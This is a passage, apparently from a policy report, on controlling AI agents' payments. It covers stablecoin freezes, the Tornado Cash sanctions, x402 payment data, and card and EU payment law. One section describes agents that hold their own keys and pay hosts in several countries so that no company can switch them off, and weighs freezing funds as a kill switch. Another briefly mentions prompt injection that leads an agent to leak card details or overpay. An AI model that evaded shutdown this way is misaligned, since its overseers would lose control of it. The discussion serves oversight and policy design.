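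Agents may also switch payment methods more readily than people do. The vDOS customers who didn't move to Bitcoin would have had to learn an unfamiliar system, and many presumably decided it wasn't worth the effort. An agent that already has a card token and a stablecoin wallet can try the wallet as soon as the card fails. The drop in traffic to cigarette sites, which came from making payment inconvenient, may therefore be a poor guide to how agents would respond.

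Agents could help investigators too, since a brand owner could use them to make thousands of test purchases cheaply. Sellers of counterfeits would probably respond with more phone calls and identity checks, which would also turn away honest customers' agents.

The companies that run agents for the public have more in common with the sellers in these cases. Meta and OpenAI are easy to find, have a lot to lose and depend on a few payment partners. A complaint that one of their agents attacked someone could go through the card network to the company, much as complaints about counterfeits went to the seller's bank. Such complaints would have little effect on a principal who runs an agent on a private computer and pays in stablecoins.

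## Evidence from public blockchains

Several kinds of company can interfere with payments on public blockchains, and some have done so for years. This matters because a principal who runs an agent on a private computer and pays in stablecoins has no card or merchant account that a bank could cancel. If nobody could stop these payments, such a person could avoid every control described so far.

### How an issuer freezes an address

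The contract behind a large stablecoin keeps a list of blocked addresses. To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to the list by sending the contract a transaction. The contract then rejects any attempt to move tokens out of that address, even if the holder signs with the right key. Circle's contract also stops a blocked address from receiving USDC. Tether, which issues USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin, can go further and destroy the tokens at a blocked address, then issue replacements to a victim or a government.

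In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, using information from American authorities. The Defiant reports that, by Tether's own count, this brought its total frozen to more than $4.4 billion, and it had helped in over 2,300 cases. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports that in January Tether had frozen $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze until then.

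Circle also reserves the right to freeze USDC in its terms, but it blocks far fewer addresses. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) found 2,418 blocked USDT addresses and 341 blocked USDC addresses in blockchain records. The analytics firm Elliptic, cited by ForkLog, counted about 5,700 blocked wallets holding $2.5 billion across all issuers by the end of 2025. These counts and Tether's total differ, probably because they cover different blockchains and periods.

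*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* found that over 94% of the blocked addresses had no match on the US Treasury's public sanctions list. Some of these addresses appeared in court records, and others behaved like phishing addresses. An issuer can therefore freeze an address at the request of the police or on its own judgment, and the holder may not know which. The law firm EMM Legal reports in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it has blocked. That could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that holders find it hard to get mistakes corrected.

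These totals don't show how quickly issuers act. Once staff have approved a freeze, it can take minutes to carry out, so much of the delay comes earlier, when someone has to notice the misconduct and persuade the issuer to act. Some of the addresses studied held little or nothing by the time the issuer blocked them, although all had previously received stablecoins. Their holders may have spent the money normally or moved it because they expected a freeze.

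The issuers have also differed in when they will act. When the Treasury sanctioned the privacy service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle blocked the listed addresses almost immediately. Tether said it would wait for instructions from law enforcement, and it did not adopt a general policy of freezing sanctioned addresses until December 2023. An agent can empty a wallet in seconds, so even an hour's delay would matter.

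### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, the American law on stablecoins, makes this ability to freeze tokens a legal requirement. It became law in July 2025, and its main provisions take effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers must have the technical means and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. They must also be able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer. American exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's token only if the issuer can also obey such orders.

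An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal. This suits freezing one agent's address after a break-in, but not stopping all agents from renting computers for break-ins, because the issuer can't tell which addresses that covers.

The duty to reject unlawful transactions is broader, and how much it adds depends on what issuers have to look for. The act requires the Treasury to write rules on money laundering and sanctions that fit each issuer's size and complexity. The hardest question is how closely an issuer should watch transfers between people who aren't its customers. Most holders get their tokens from an exchange or another holder, so the issuer has never checked who they are.

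### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

An issuer can freeze tokens because it controls the contract. Rules are harder to enforce on Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that pool deposits of equal size, because nobody has controlled these programs since the developers gave up the power to change or stop them in 2020. A user might deposit one ether, Ethereum's own currency, wait while others do the same, and then withdraw one ether to a fresh address. If a thousand people have deposits in the pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose money came out.

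On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. This was the first time it had sanctioned a smart contract of this kind. Economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere measured the effects to the end of 2023. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), they compare average weekly activity before and after the announcement:

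| Weekly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 |

Total transactions fell by 72% after the sanctions. The programs kept working, but the main websites people used to reach them went down, and some exchanges refused transactions involving the listed addresses. The comparison has no control group, and cryptocurrency markets were also weak in 2022, but activity fell so suddenly after the announcement that the sanctions probably caused most of the drop.

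The pools recovered better than the traffic. After a wave of withdrawals, deposits built up again, and the 0.1, 1 and 10 ether pools held more on average after the sanctions than before. Only the 100 ether pool, which holds most of the money, held less. Privacy depends partly on how many deposits are in the pool, so the service remained useful to the people who kept using it.

Brownworth and colleagues measured use, and their data can't show whether the people who left were launderers or ordinary users who wanted privacy. Law-abiding Americans had the most reason to leave because the sanctions bound them directly, so a 72% fall in transactions doesn't imply a 72% fall in laundering.

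### The firms that process blocks

A transaction on Ethereum takes effect only when it becomes part of a block. Specialised firms called builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. For each block, the network randomly picks a participant called a proposer, who usually accepts whichever builder's block pays the most. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders made about 79% of the blocks in their sample. If all builders had refused Tornado Cash transactions, users would have had to find proposers willing to assemble blocks themselves.

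At first, many large Ethereum block builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a trial court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts, and several builders stopped within weeks. From then until early December, Titan Builder, which had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks that year, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through major builders.

One firm was enough to keep the service working. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If a share *s* of blocks is open to a transaction, and each block is equally likely to be open, the average wait is roughly

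12 ÷ *s* seconds

With *s* at 10.6%, the wait is just under two minutes. If builders with 99% of the blocks refused, it would be only 20 minutes. Refusal by most builders therefore delays a payment, and only near-unanimous refusal prevents it. A single card issuer can stop a payment on its card, because the payer can't take the declined transaction to another issuer.

Money doesn't seem to explain why some firms continued to include Tornado Cash transactions, since blocks containing them paid lower fees on average. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the decision to principle and think legal uncertainty also mattered. The builders changed course after the ruling, which supports the role of legal uncertainty. It also suggests that legal pressure on a handful of firms could make a blockchain much less open than its design implies, even if the last holdout is hard to remove.

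The two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained these transactions, while some smaller proposers never did. Proposers can't see a block's contents before choosing it, but they know who built it, so they could avoid these transactions if they wanted to.

### The appeal and the prosecutions

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. American sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts aren't property, because nobody owns them or can keep anyone else from using them. It left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

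The ruling doesn't protect stablecoins in the same way, because a stablecoin's issuer controls its contract and holds the assets that back the tokens. It also wouldn't protect a program whose developer kept the power to change it. Developers who want to avoid sanctions on their code therefore have a reason to give up control of it, but then they couldn't correct mistakes or stop abuse.

Prosecutors have also charged developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left detention in early 2025 to prepare an appeal, which still has no hearing date. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who can't change a program should be held responsible forever for what strangers do with it, according to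 *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, from the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with the developers.

In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. A judge has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), and Storm has asked for an acquittal. Prosecutors charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, but had not arrested him when Storm went on trial.

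The two prosecutions may deter people from writing similar programs, or at least from earning money from them. But they can't remove existing programs or change what an agent can technically do with them.

### What x402 payments consist of

Tornado Cash shows how people respond to enforcement on a blockchain. The best available data on agents come from x402, the protocol for buying web services. A typical purchase has five steps:

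1. The agent asks a web service for something, such as a market price.
2. The service replies with the web's long-neglected status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and an address.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move that amount of a stablecoin, usually USDC, to the address.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
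5. The service delivers the result.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and neither side has a right to reverse the payment.

The analytics firm Chainalysis counts more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) presents this count as a sign that commerce by agents is maturing quickly. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports that agents made 8 million payments in a month on the XRP Ledger, another blockchain.

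*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Shoppers who use Muse spend over $200 per purchase on average, so about 220,000 of their purchases would match that total.

The researchers traced who funded each paying wallet and where the recipients sent the money next. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a company may fill many customers' wallets from one account. It is more suspicious when the recipient sends the money back to whoever funded the payers. Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three groups:

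| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21% | 54% |
| To a recipient linked to the payer, in a group that wasn't fully closed | 64% | 17% |
| To a recipient with no known link to the payer | 15% | 29% |

Three wallets made nearly all the payments from a wallet to itself. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In a second group of payments, one operator's 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to that operator's own address, and 98% of the money went back to its source.

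Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators cover the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. A higher number can also bring benefits, since public rankings order services by number of payments and some tokens are marketed on payment volume. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily volume had its largest sustained fall. Between October and December, the number of paying addresses had already dropped from 175,000 to 47,000, while payments per address rose from 23 to 920.

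Only the first group of payments is certainly artificial. Some of the second could reflect real customers of a platform that keeps its own accounts, although those payments still don't show money passing between independent parties. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate genuine commerce at between $188,000, the amount traced to services in the main public catalogue from payers with no known link to them, and $20.3 million, the total that was not provably artificial. The true figure could be well above the lower bound, which excludes sellers outside the catalogue.

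The catalogue also suggests a small market. It listed about 25,000 services on Base, but these shared only 811 receiving addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

### Whether chokepoints re-form

The x402 data partly support Denton's prediction that blockchains will develop hubs of their own, since activity is highly concentrated. One facilitator, probably Coinbase's own, handled 64% of the x402 payments on Base, and one handled 68% on Solana, another blockchain. When Ling and colleagues grouped addresses by operator, three operators accounted for half of the payments on Base. This concentration is harder to see without the grouping, because it takes 112 individual addresses to account for the same share.

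All the payments counted on Base were in USDC, partly because the counting method relies on a record that the USDC contract creates. But x402 also settles mostly in USDC, so Circle, which issues the token, could block most agents that use x402 on Base if it knew which addresses to block.

Much of this concentration comes from a few operators paying themselves, however, so it's weak evidence of where genuine trade would concentrate. The hubs also differ in how much they can prevent:

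| Hub | What its refusal stops | What the payer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of that token from the address | Use other tokens or money held elsewhere |
| x402 facilitator | Payments through that facilitator | Use another facilitator |
| Block builder | Payments in blocks that it builds | Wait for another builder's block |

Denton's claim holds best for issuers. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and the authorisation that an agent signs doesn't depend on any one of them, so even a facilitator with 64% of the traffic may not be a chokepoint. For builders, the Tornado Cash case shows that transactions can still get through when the industry is concentrated. Market share is therefore a poor measure of control, and it's more useful to know whether the payer can go elsewhere and how much that costs.

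Issuers may also lose power if they use it often. If Circle started refusing agents' lawful purchases, some sellers would probably accept a token that nobody can freeze. Those sellers would take on more risk, because the prices of ether and similar currencies change a lot from week to week. Issuers' power comes largely from sellers' preference for stable prices.

### Agents that hold their own keys

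A company can switch off most agents that make payments, but not all of them. *SoK* describes how OpenClaw, a free software framework for running agents, can let the AI model control a private key directly. The principal can run the agent on a home computer, and no wallet company has to approve its payments.

Such an agent still depends on its principal's computer. An agent that pays for its own hosting and keeps copies with several companies in different countries is more worrying, because each company can shut down only its own copy. If the key to the agent's money sits inside a sealed area of a processor, the company that owns the machine may be unable to read the key and take the money. Running a large language model on a blockchain instead would be far too expensive, because thousands of computers repeat every step of a smart contract.

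Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, and add that researchers still have to establish which of these threats are realistic. The x402 data give some reason to doubt that agents could support themselves today by selling services. Half of the catalogue addresses that had received any payment had earned less than $4 in total, and the $188,000 traced to catalogue services averages about $670 a day for all of them combined. But an agent could also be funded by its principal, trading profits or theft.

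Cutting off an agent's money is more useful when nobody can switch the agent off, and Denton's idea of a financial kill switch is most plausible in that case. The agent has to pay its hosts regularly, so a host that discovers what it is running can report the paying address. If the agent keeps its savings in USDC or USDT at that address, the issuer can freeze them, and the hosts will stop service when the bills go unpaid. Freezing works much less well if the agent has spread its savings over many addresses or holds a currency without an issuer.

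### Exchanges and other conversion points

Governments can also enforce rules where tokens are converted into ordinary money. An exchange can identify an account holder, refuse tokens from a blocked address, freeze a suspicious balance and comply with a court order. In 2013 the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau classified exchanges and token administrators, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters, which have to register and check their customers. Allen and colleagues cite this as an example of regulators adapting to a system without central control.

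Brownworth and colleagues think refusals by exchanges most likely contributed to the fall in Tornado Cash's use, since money that an exchange won't accept is harder to spend. Exchanges can also help to identify principals. Ling and colleagues traced the first money in the three self-paying wallets to two exchanges, Binance and Gate. They could go no further, but an investigator with a court order could ask the exchanges whose accounts the money came from.

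Conversion points cover only part of an agent's activity, though. An agent that earns stablecoins from one service and spends them at another may never use an exchange. The businesses it pays usually do, because they pay staff and electricity bills in ordinary money. But an exchange that takes a deposit from a cloud company sees only the company's combined revenue and cannot tell that $40 of it came from an agent that was guessing passwords.

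Exchanges are better at identifying the person behind an agent than at controlling what the agent buys. They are also better at stopping someone from cashing out a large theft than at stopping small purchases. A thief with $10 million in tokens will eventually want ordinary money, but an agent with $500 in tokens to spend on computing can do all its damage without converting them.

### What a ledger cannot show

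A public ledger is unusually good evidence of what moved, when, and between which addresses. It doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent a payment, because a person who clicks "pay" and an agent that decides alone can produce the same signed authorisation. The ledger also doesn't label payments as x402, since it doesn't record the web request that led to the payment. Ling and colleagues had to infer the label from the type of transfer and a list of known facilitators.

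Payers of advertised services that belonged to no known operator were much more active at some hours of the day than others, which suggests that people's working hours shaped the demand. Wallets in the artificial groups paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. But a person can schedule payments through the night, and an agent may work only when its principal is awake, so timing can help describe groups of payers but can't show whether a person or an agent sent any one payment.

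The ledger also doesn't record what the buyer got, whether the seller delivered or what the purchase was for. Two addresses with no visible link may have the same owner. Blockchain data can therefore support a rule about addresses, such as a freeze, much better than a rule about agents. If a law required principals to register the wallets their agents control, as Denton suggests, a regulator could look up the registered wallets but could not find the unregistered ones by reading the ledger.

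## What the law requires and forbids

Courts and regulators have to determine who is behind an agent, even though a ledger can't show this, because someone must bear the loss from a bad purchase, pass the identity checks and hold any licence the business needs. Existing payment law covers much of this reasonably well, although legislators wrote it with people in mind. It is much less clear who could order a wallet or a card network to enforce rules on what agents buy.

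### Who counts as the customer

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money or be a bank's customer. When an agent pays with a household's card, the customer is the cardholder. American law also allows software to bind the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

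That leaves open how far an agent's authority goes and how a bank should check it. *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's notes on a June discussion, records a complaint that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Several participants replied that the problem is old and that the law hasn't fully resolved it even for human intermediaries.

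When the company behind an agent holds the money, the bank's customer is that company rather than the user. Suppose a platform collects $500 from each of 1,000 users and lets its agents spend it from a single bank account. The bank has checked the platform but none of the users, and every payment carries the platform's name. Only the platform can connect a purchase to the user who wanted it, so identifying that user reliably depends on the platform's own checks.

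### When a company that runs agents needs a licence

American federal rules define money transmission broadly, as accepting money or a substitute for it from one person and sending it to another person or place. Transmitters must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and nearly every state requires its own licence. Roman Storm was convicted in the Tornado Cash case of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

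Whether a company needs a licence depends mostly on who controls the money, and hardly at all on how autonomous the software is. FinCEN's guidance from 2019 treats a company as a transmitter if it holds customers' tokens and controls them, but not if it only supplies software with which people hold their own. A company that has one of two required keys, and can't move money alone, may also fall outside the definition. For agents, this suggests the following:

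- A firm whose agent spends the firm's own money is just a buyer and needs no licence.
- A platform whose agents pass a user's card token to a seller probably doesn't need one, because the money never passes through the platform.
- A platform that collects users' money and pays sellers from its own account probably does, unless an exemption applies.
- A company that holds the complete keys to its users' stablecoin wallets probably does too.

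In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also looks at what a company does. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports the FCA's warning that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation. A product can also come to need authorisation as it gains functions, and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that starts by presenting financial information.

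Participants at the roundtable suggested that an existing British licence for payment initiation, in which a company starts a payment from a customer's account at another bank, might suit agents. The fit is imperfect because the rules forbid the company to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment, and choosing the amount and payee is much of a shopping agent's job. A platform could ask the user to approve each exact payment, but then the agent would no longer be buying on its own.

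### A $120 part that doesn't fit

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to buy a drain pump for a dishwasher and expects to pay about $60. The agent misreads the model number and buys a $120 pump for a different machine. The seller described the pump accurately and shipped it on time, and nobody committed fraud.

If the agent used an American debit card, the payment falls under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card promptly. But a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to whoever made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that the permission has ended. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that this holds even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The regulation refers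 to a "person", which software isn't, but that probably doesn't help the homeowner, because if the agent is only a tool, the homeowner made the transfer and the bank still owes nothing.

Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether a payment was authorised. If hostile text gets the agent to reveal the homeowner's card number and a thief uses it, the transfer is unauthorised because the thief obtained the number by fraud. If the text instead gets the agent to buy an overpriced pump, the bank can argue that the homeowner authorised the payment because the homeowner chose the agent that made it. Similar attacks could therefore leave the loss with the bank or the customer, depending on whether the thief or the agent makes the payment.

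A credit card gives the homeowner a better chance. Under Regulation Z, a purchase is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the consumer can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, so the homeowner could refuse the pump and ask the issuer to remove the charge. The seller would answer that it delivered what the agent ordered. It could add that the agent was the consumer's "designee", whose acceptance counts under the regulation.

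Goodwin expects some buyers to present ordinary regret as a failed delivery, and merchants to bear the loss in practice. Merchants can contest a chargeback, and a signed AP2 mandate would be useful evidence. It would support the seller if it allowed any drain pump up to $150, and the homeowner if it named the right model and a $60 ceiling. In the second case, though, a working check should have blocked the order.

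Businesses have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumers. State law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most transfers from business accounts. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. A firm that lets an agent pass the procedure therefore accepts most of the risk of the payments the agent sends.

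Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and British rules based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the right credentials isn't enough by itself to prove consent. But the homeowner set the agent to work, so a claim that the payment was unauthorised looks weak.

Another right in the same rules may work better. A payer has eight weeks to request a refund of an authorised payment made through the seller, as card payments are, if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. If the authorisation was the homeowner's original instruction, it named no exact amount, and twice the normal price for such a part is arguably more than the homeowner could reasonably have expected. If the authorisation was the agent's approval at checkout,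 it named the exact price, so the homeowner can't use this right. PSD2 doesn't settle which of these counts as the authorisation when software chooses the purchase.

The simplest remedy comes from consumer law rather than payment law. Consumers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The homeowner could send the pump back, perhaps paying the postage, and nobody would have to decide what the agent was allowed to do. The United States has no general right of this kind, though many shops accept returns. The European right excludes businesses, so a firm whose agent rented the wrong machine couldn't use it.

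If the agent paid in stablecoins from the homeowner's own wallet, the homeowner has the same legal claims against the seller but no bank to pursue them through. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some consumer accounts that hold stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal in May. The proposal would have done little for people who hold their own keys, because no financial institution holds their account.

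The result changes a good deal if the facts change:

| Payment | The agent chose the wrong part | The seller misdescribed the part | A thief used the payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Buyer bears the loss | Seller, if a chargeback succeeds | Mostly the bank, if the buyer reports it quickly |
| US credit card | Buyer on a strict reading, often the seller in practice | Seller | Issuer or seller, with the buyer liable for at most $50 |
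| EU or UK card | Buyer, unless the part goes back or the amount was unexpected | Seller | Mostly the bank, unless the buyer was grossly careless |
| Stablecoin from the buyer's own wallet | Buyer, unless the seller takes it back | Buyer, unless the seller or a court provides a refund | Buyer, unless someone freezes the tokens in time |

### Claims against the company behind the agent

The homeowner might have more success suing the platform that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers such suits the real legal risk, because the rules between users and platforms lack the relative clarity of those between customers and banks. Courts would have to apply general principles case by case, looking at what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

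Some disputes will be about limits that the user stated. In an example from the roundtable, a shopper sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. A wallet can prevent that dispute. Disputes over conditions that nobody thought to state are harder to prevent. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight within every preference the user selected, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. No user can list all such conditions in advance, and a platform that asked about each one would put off most customers.

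In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed about a fare by the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The decision supports holding a shop liable for its own sales agent, and there was little disagreement about this at the roundtable. It's less clear that the same reasoning applies to a platform whose agent works for the buyer, especially if the buyer agreed to terms that limit the platform's liability.

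The other case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned trades that two computer programs made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. A party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about its mistake. Because programs know nothing, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input. An AI agent's developer usually knows even less about a particular deal, so a buyer whose agent pays double for a pump probably could not escape the contract on this ground.

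Goodwin advises platforms to define the agent's authority precisely, keep a retrievable record of what the user approved, and pause for confirmation when a seller or an amount is unusual. It also notes that banks can reduce their exposure by restricting agents' use of their cards. That freedom may have limits, since regulators were reportedly examining in December whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

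### Strong customer authentication

PSD2 also has a rule that clearly assumes a human payer. For most online payments, the bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This check produces a code, which must be tied to a specific amount and payee so that it fails if either changes.

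An agent has no fingerprint, but its principal could give it a password and a device key. The law requires these elements to be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't also get the other, and an attacker who took over the agent might get both at once. The required link to an amount and payee is harder to meet. A person can easily satisfy it when approving a €60 pump from a named shop, but not when telling an agent to buy a pump once the price falls, because nobody knows the payee or the amount yet.

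The exemptions only partly help. A bank may skip the check for payments to sellers on the customer's list of trusted payees, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments through some secure corporate systems. It may also skip the check for remote payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent that buys data for 10 cents a time could make 1,000 payments under the value limit, but only five under the number limit.

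Banks also have a financial reason to insist on the check. If a bank doesn't require strong authentication and a payment is unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents pay without strong authentication therefore takes on the fraud risk. No European law on this point mentions agents, so which agents can pay depends largely on this general liability rule.

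The EU is replacing these rules. The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The agreed changes mainly concern fraud. Banks would have to refund more customers tricked by criminals posing as the bank, and online platforms that ignored reports of scams could owe banks money. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs an agent's purchase in December 2026. The new fraud duties would give banks more reason to watch agents' payments, but wouldn't require them to judge what agents buy.

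### Where the authority for a conduct rule could come from

A card network doesn't need a statute to refuse unregistered agents, because it can ban them in its contracts. Under PSD2, however, a bank can't refuse an authorised payment that meets every condition in its agreement with the customer unless another law forbids the payment. A European bank that wanted to stop agents from renting certain machines would therefore need either a term its customers had accepted or a law forbidding the payments.

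Legislatures can make law, but American courts place some limits on their power to delegate public authority to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme in which a private company helps run a telecommunications fund, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions.

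The American gambling act falls within this limit because Congress itself made the rule. A law that let Visa decide which purchases by agents endanger the public, and bound every other network to that decision, would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts might uphold an intermediate design in which an industry body proposes a list of services that agents may not buy, a regulator approves or rejects the list after public comment, and payment companies apply the approved list.

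A buyer's right to challenge a decision also depends on who makes it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government but generally not private companies. If a public agency ordered the suspension of a firm's credentials, a court would apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing what the firm stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest in acting quickly. An order that stopped every agent a firm owned, based only on one cloud company's claim, would seem to need a prompt hearing, while a short suspension of one agent might not. If a card network suspended the credentials under its own contract, the firm would have only the rights provided by that contract and any applicable statute.

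European payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, where possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. Rules against money laundering often do forbid an explanation. In Britain, since April 2026, providers of most new payment accounts must give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before ending the contract, with exceptions for serious crime. Ninety days is reasonable for a household that has to find another bank, but far too long when an agent is attacking someone's computers. A conduct rule for agents would probably need fast suspension followed by fast review, which neither set of rules provides.

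### Government pressure without a law

Officials have sometimes got companies to refuse service through informal means, as in the WikiLeaks case. The Supreme Court restated the limits on this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting that she would be less interested in pursuing its regulatory violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also issued letters urging banks and insurers to reconsider such ties. The court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress its speech.

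In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for sex. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, finding that his letters were threats and that the networks had given in to them. Dart had no authority to regulate either network, so the case shows how little pressure it may take for a payment company to drop a customer.

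These cases protect speech, so they would protect only some of agents' purchases. An official who pressed card networks to block agents from donating to a campaign, or from buying political advertising, would face the same objection as Vullo. Renting a computer isn't speech in most cases, so a firm that lost access to rented computers would usually need another argument. Remedies are also weak. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

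### Privacy and automated refusals

A payment company would need more information to enforce conduct rules, and the law on that information varies widely from place to place. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. Congress responded two years later with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires a federal agency to use a subpoena, warrant or similar process to get an individual's bank records, and often to notify the customer.

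Those rules developed when a bank record showed an amount and a payee. If banks also received the itemised carts that AP2 now sends only to sellers, the government could obtain them through the same legal process. The act limits what the government can demand but does much less to restrict what a bank may collect and analyse for its own purposes.

Under European data protection law, a company must have a legal basis for handling personal data, collect no more than it needs, and use the data only for purposes compatible with the original one. A law requiring item-level checks could provide that basis, but the law would have to be proportionate. Collecting data on every shopper's groceries to catch a few prohibited purchases by agents would be hard to justify.

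The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An identity provider that automatically scored agents or suspended their credentials might fall under the same rule, even if a bank made the final refusal. Shutting a sole trader's agents out of every payment network is probably significant enough to count, though refusing one €40 purchase probably isn't. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, but people can still ask for human review and contest the result.

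### Payments that cross borders

Suppose a French firm's agent, running on a server in Ireland, pays a cloud company in Singapore with a stablecoin issued in the United States. Authorities in any of these countries might claim jurisdiction over the payment. The roundtable's notes call agentic payments "natively jurisdiction-blind" and say that every regulatory framework under discussion is national. Some participants expected separate markets to form along national borders.

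National rules can contradict each other. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including many of those on Iran and Cuba. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, suspended some Iranian banks anyway. An automated check can't satisfy both laws, so whoever writes the code has to choose which to break. Companies tend to break the one with the smaller penalty.

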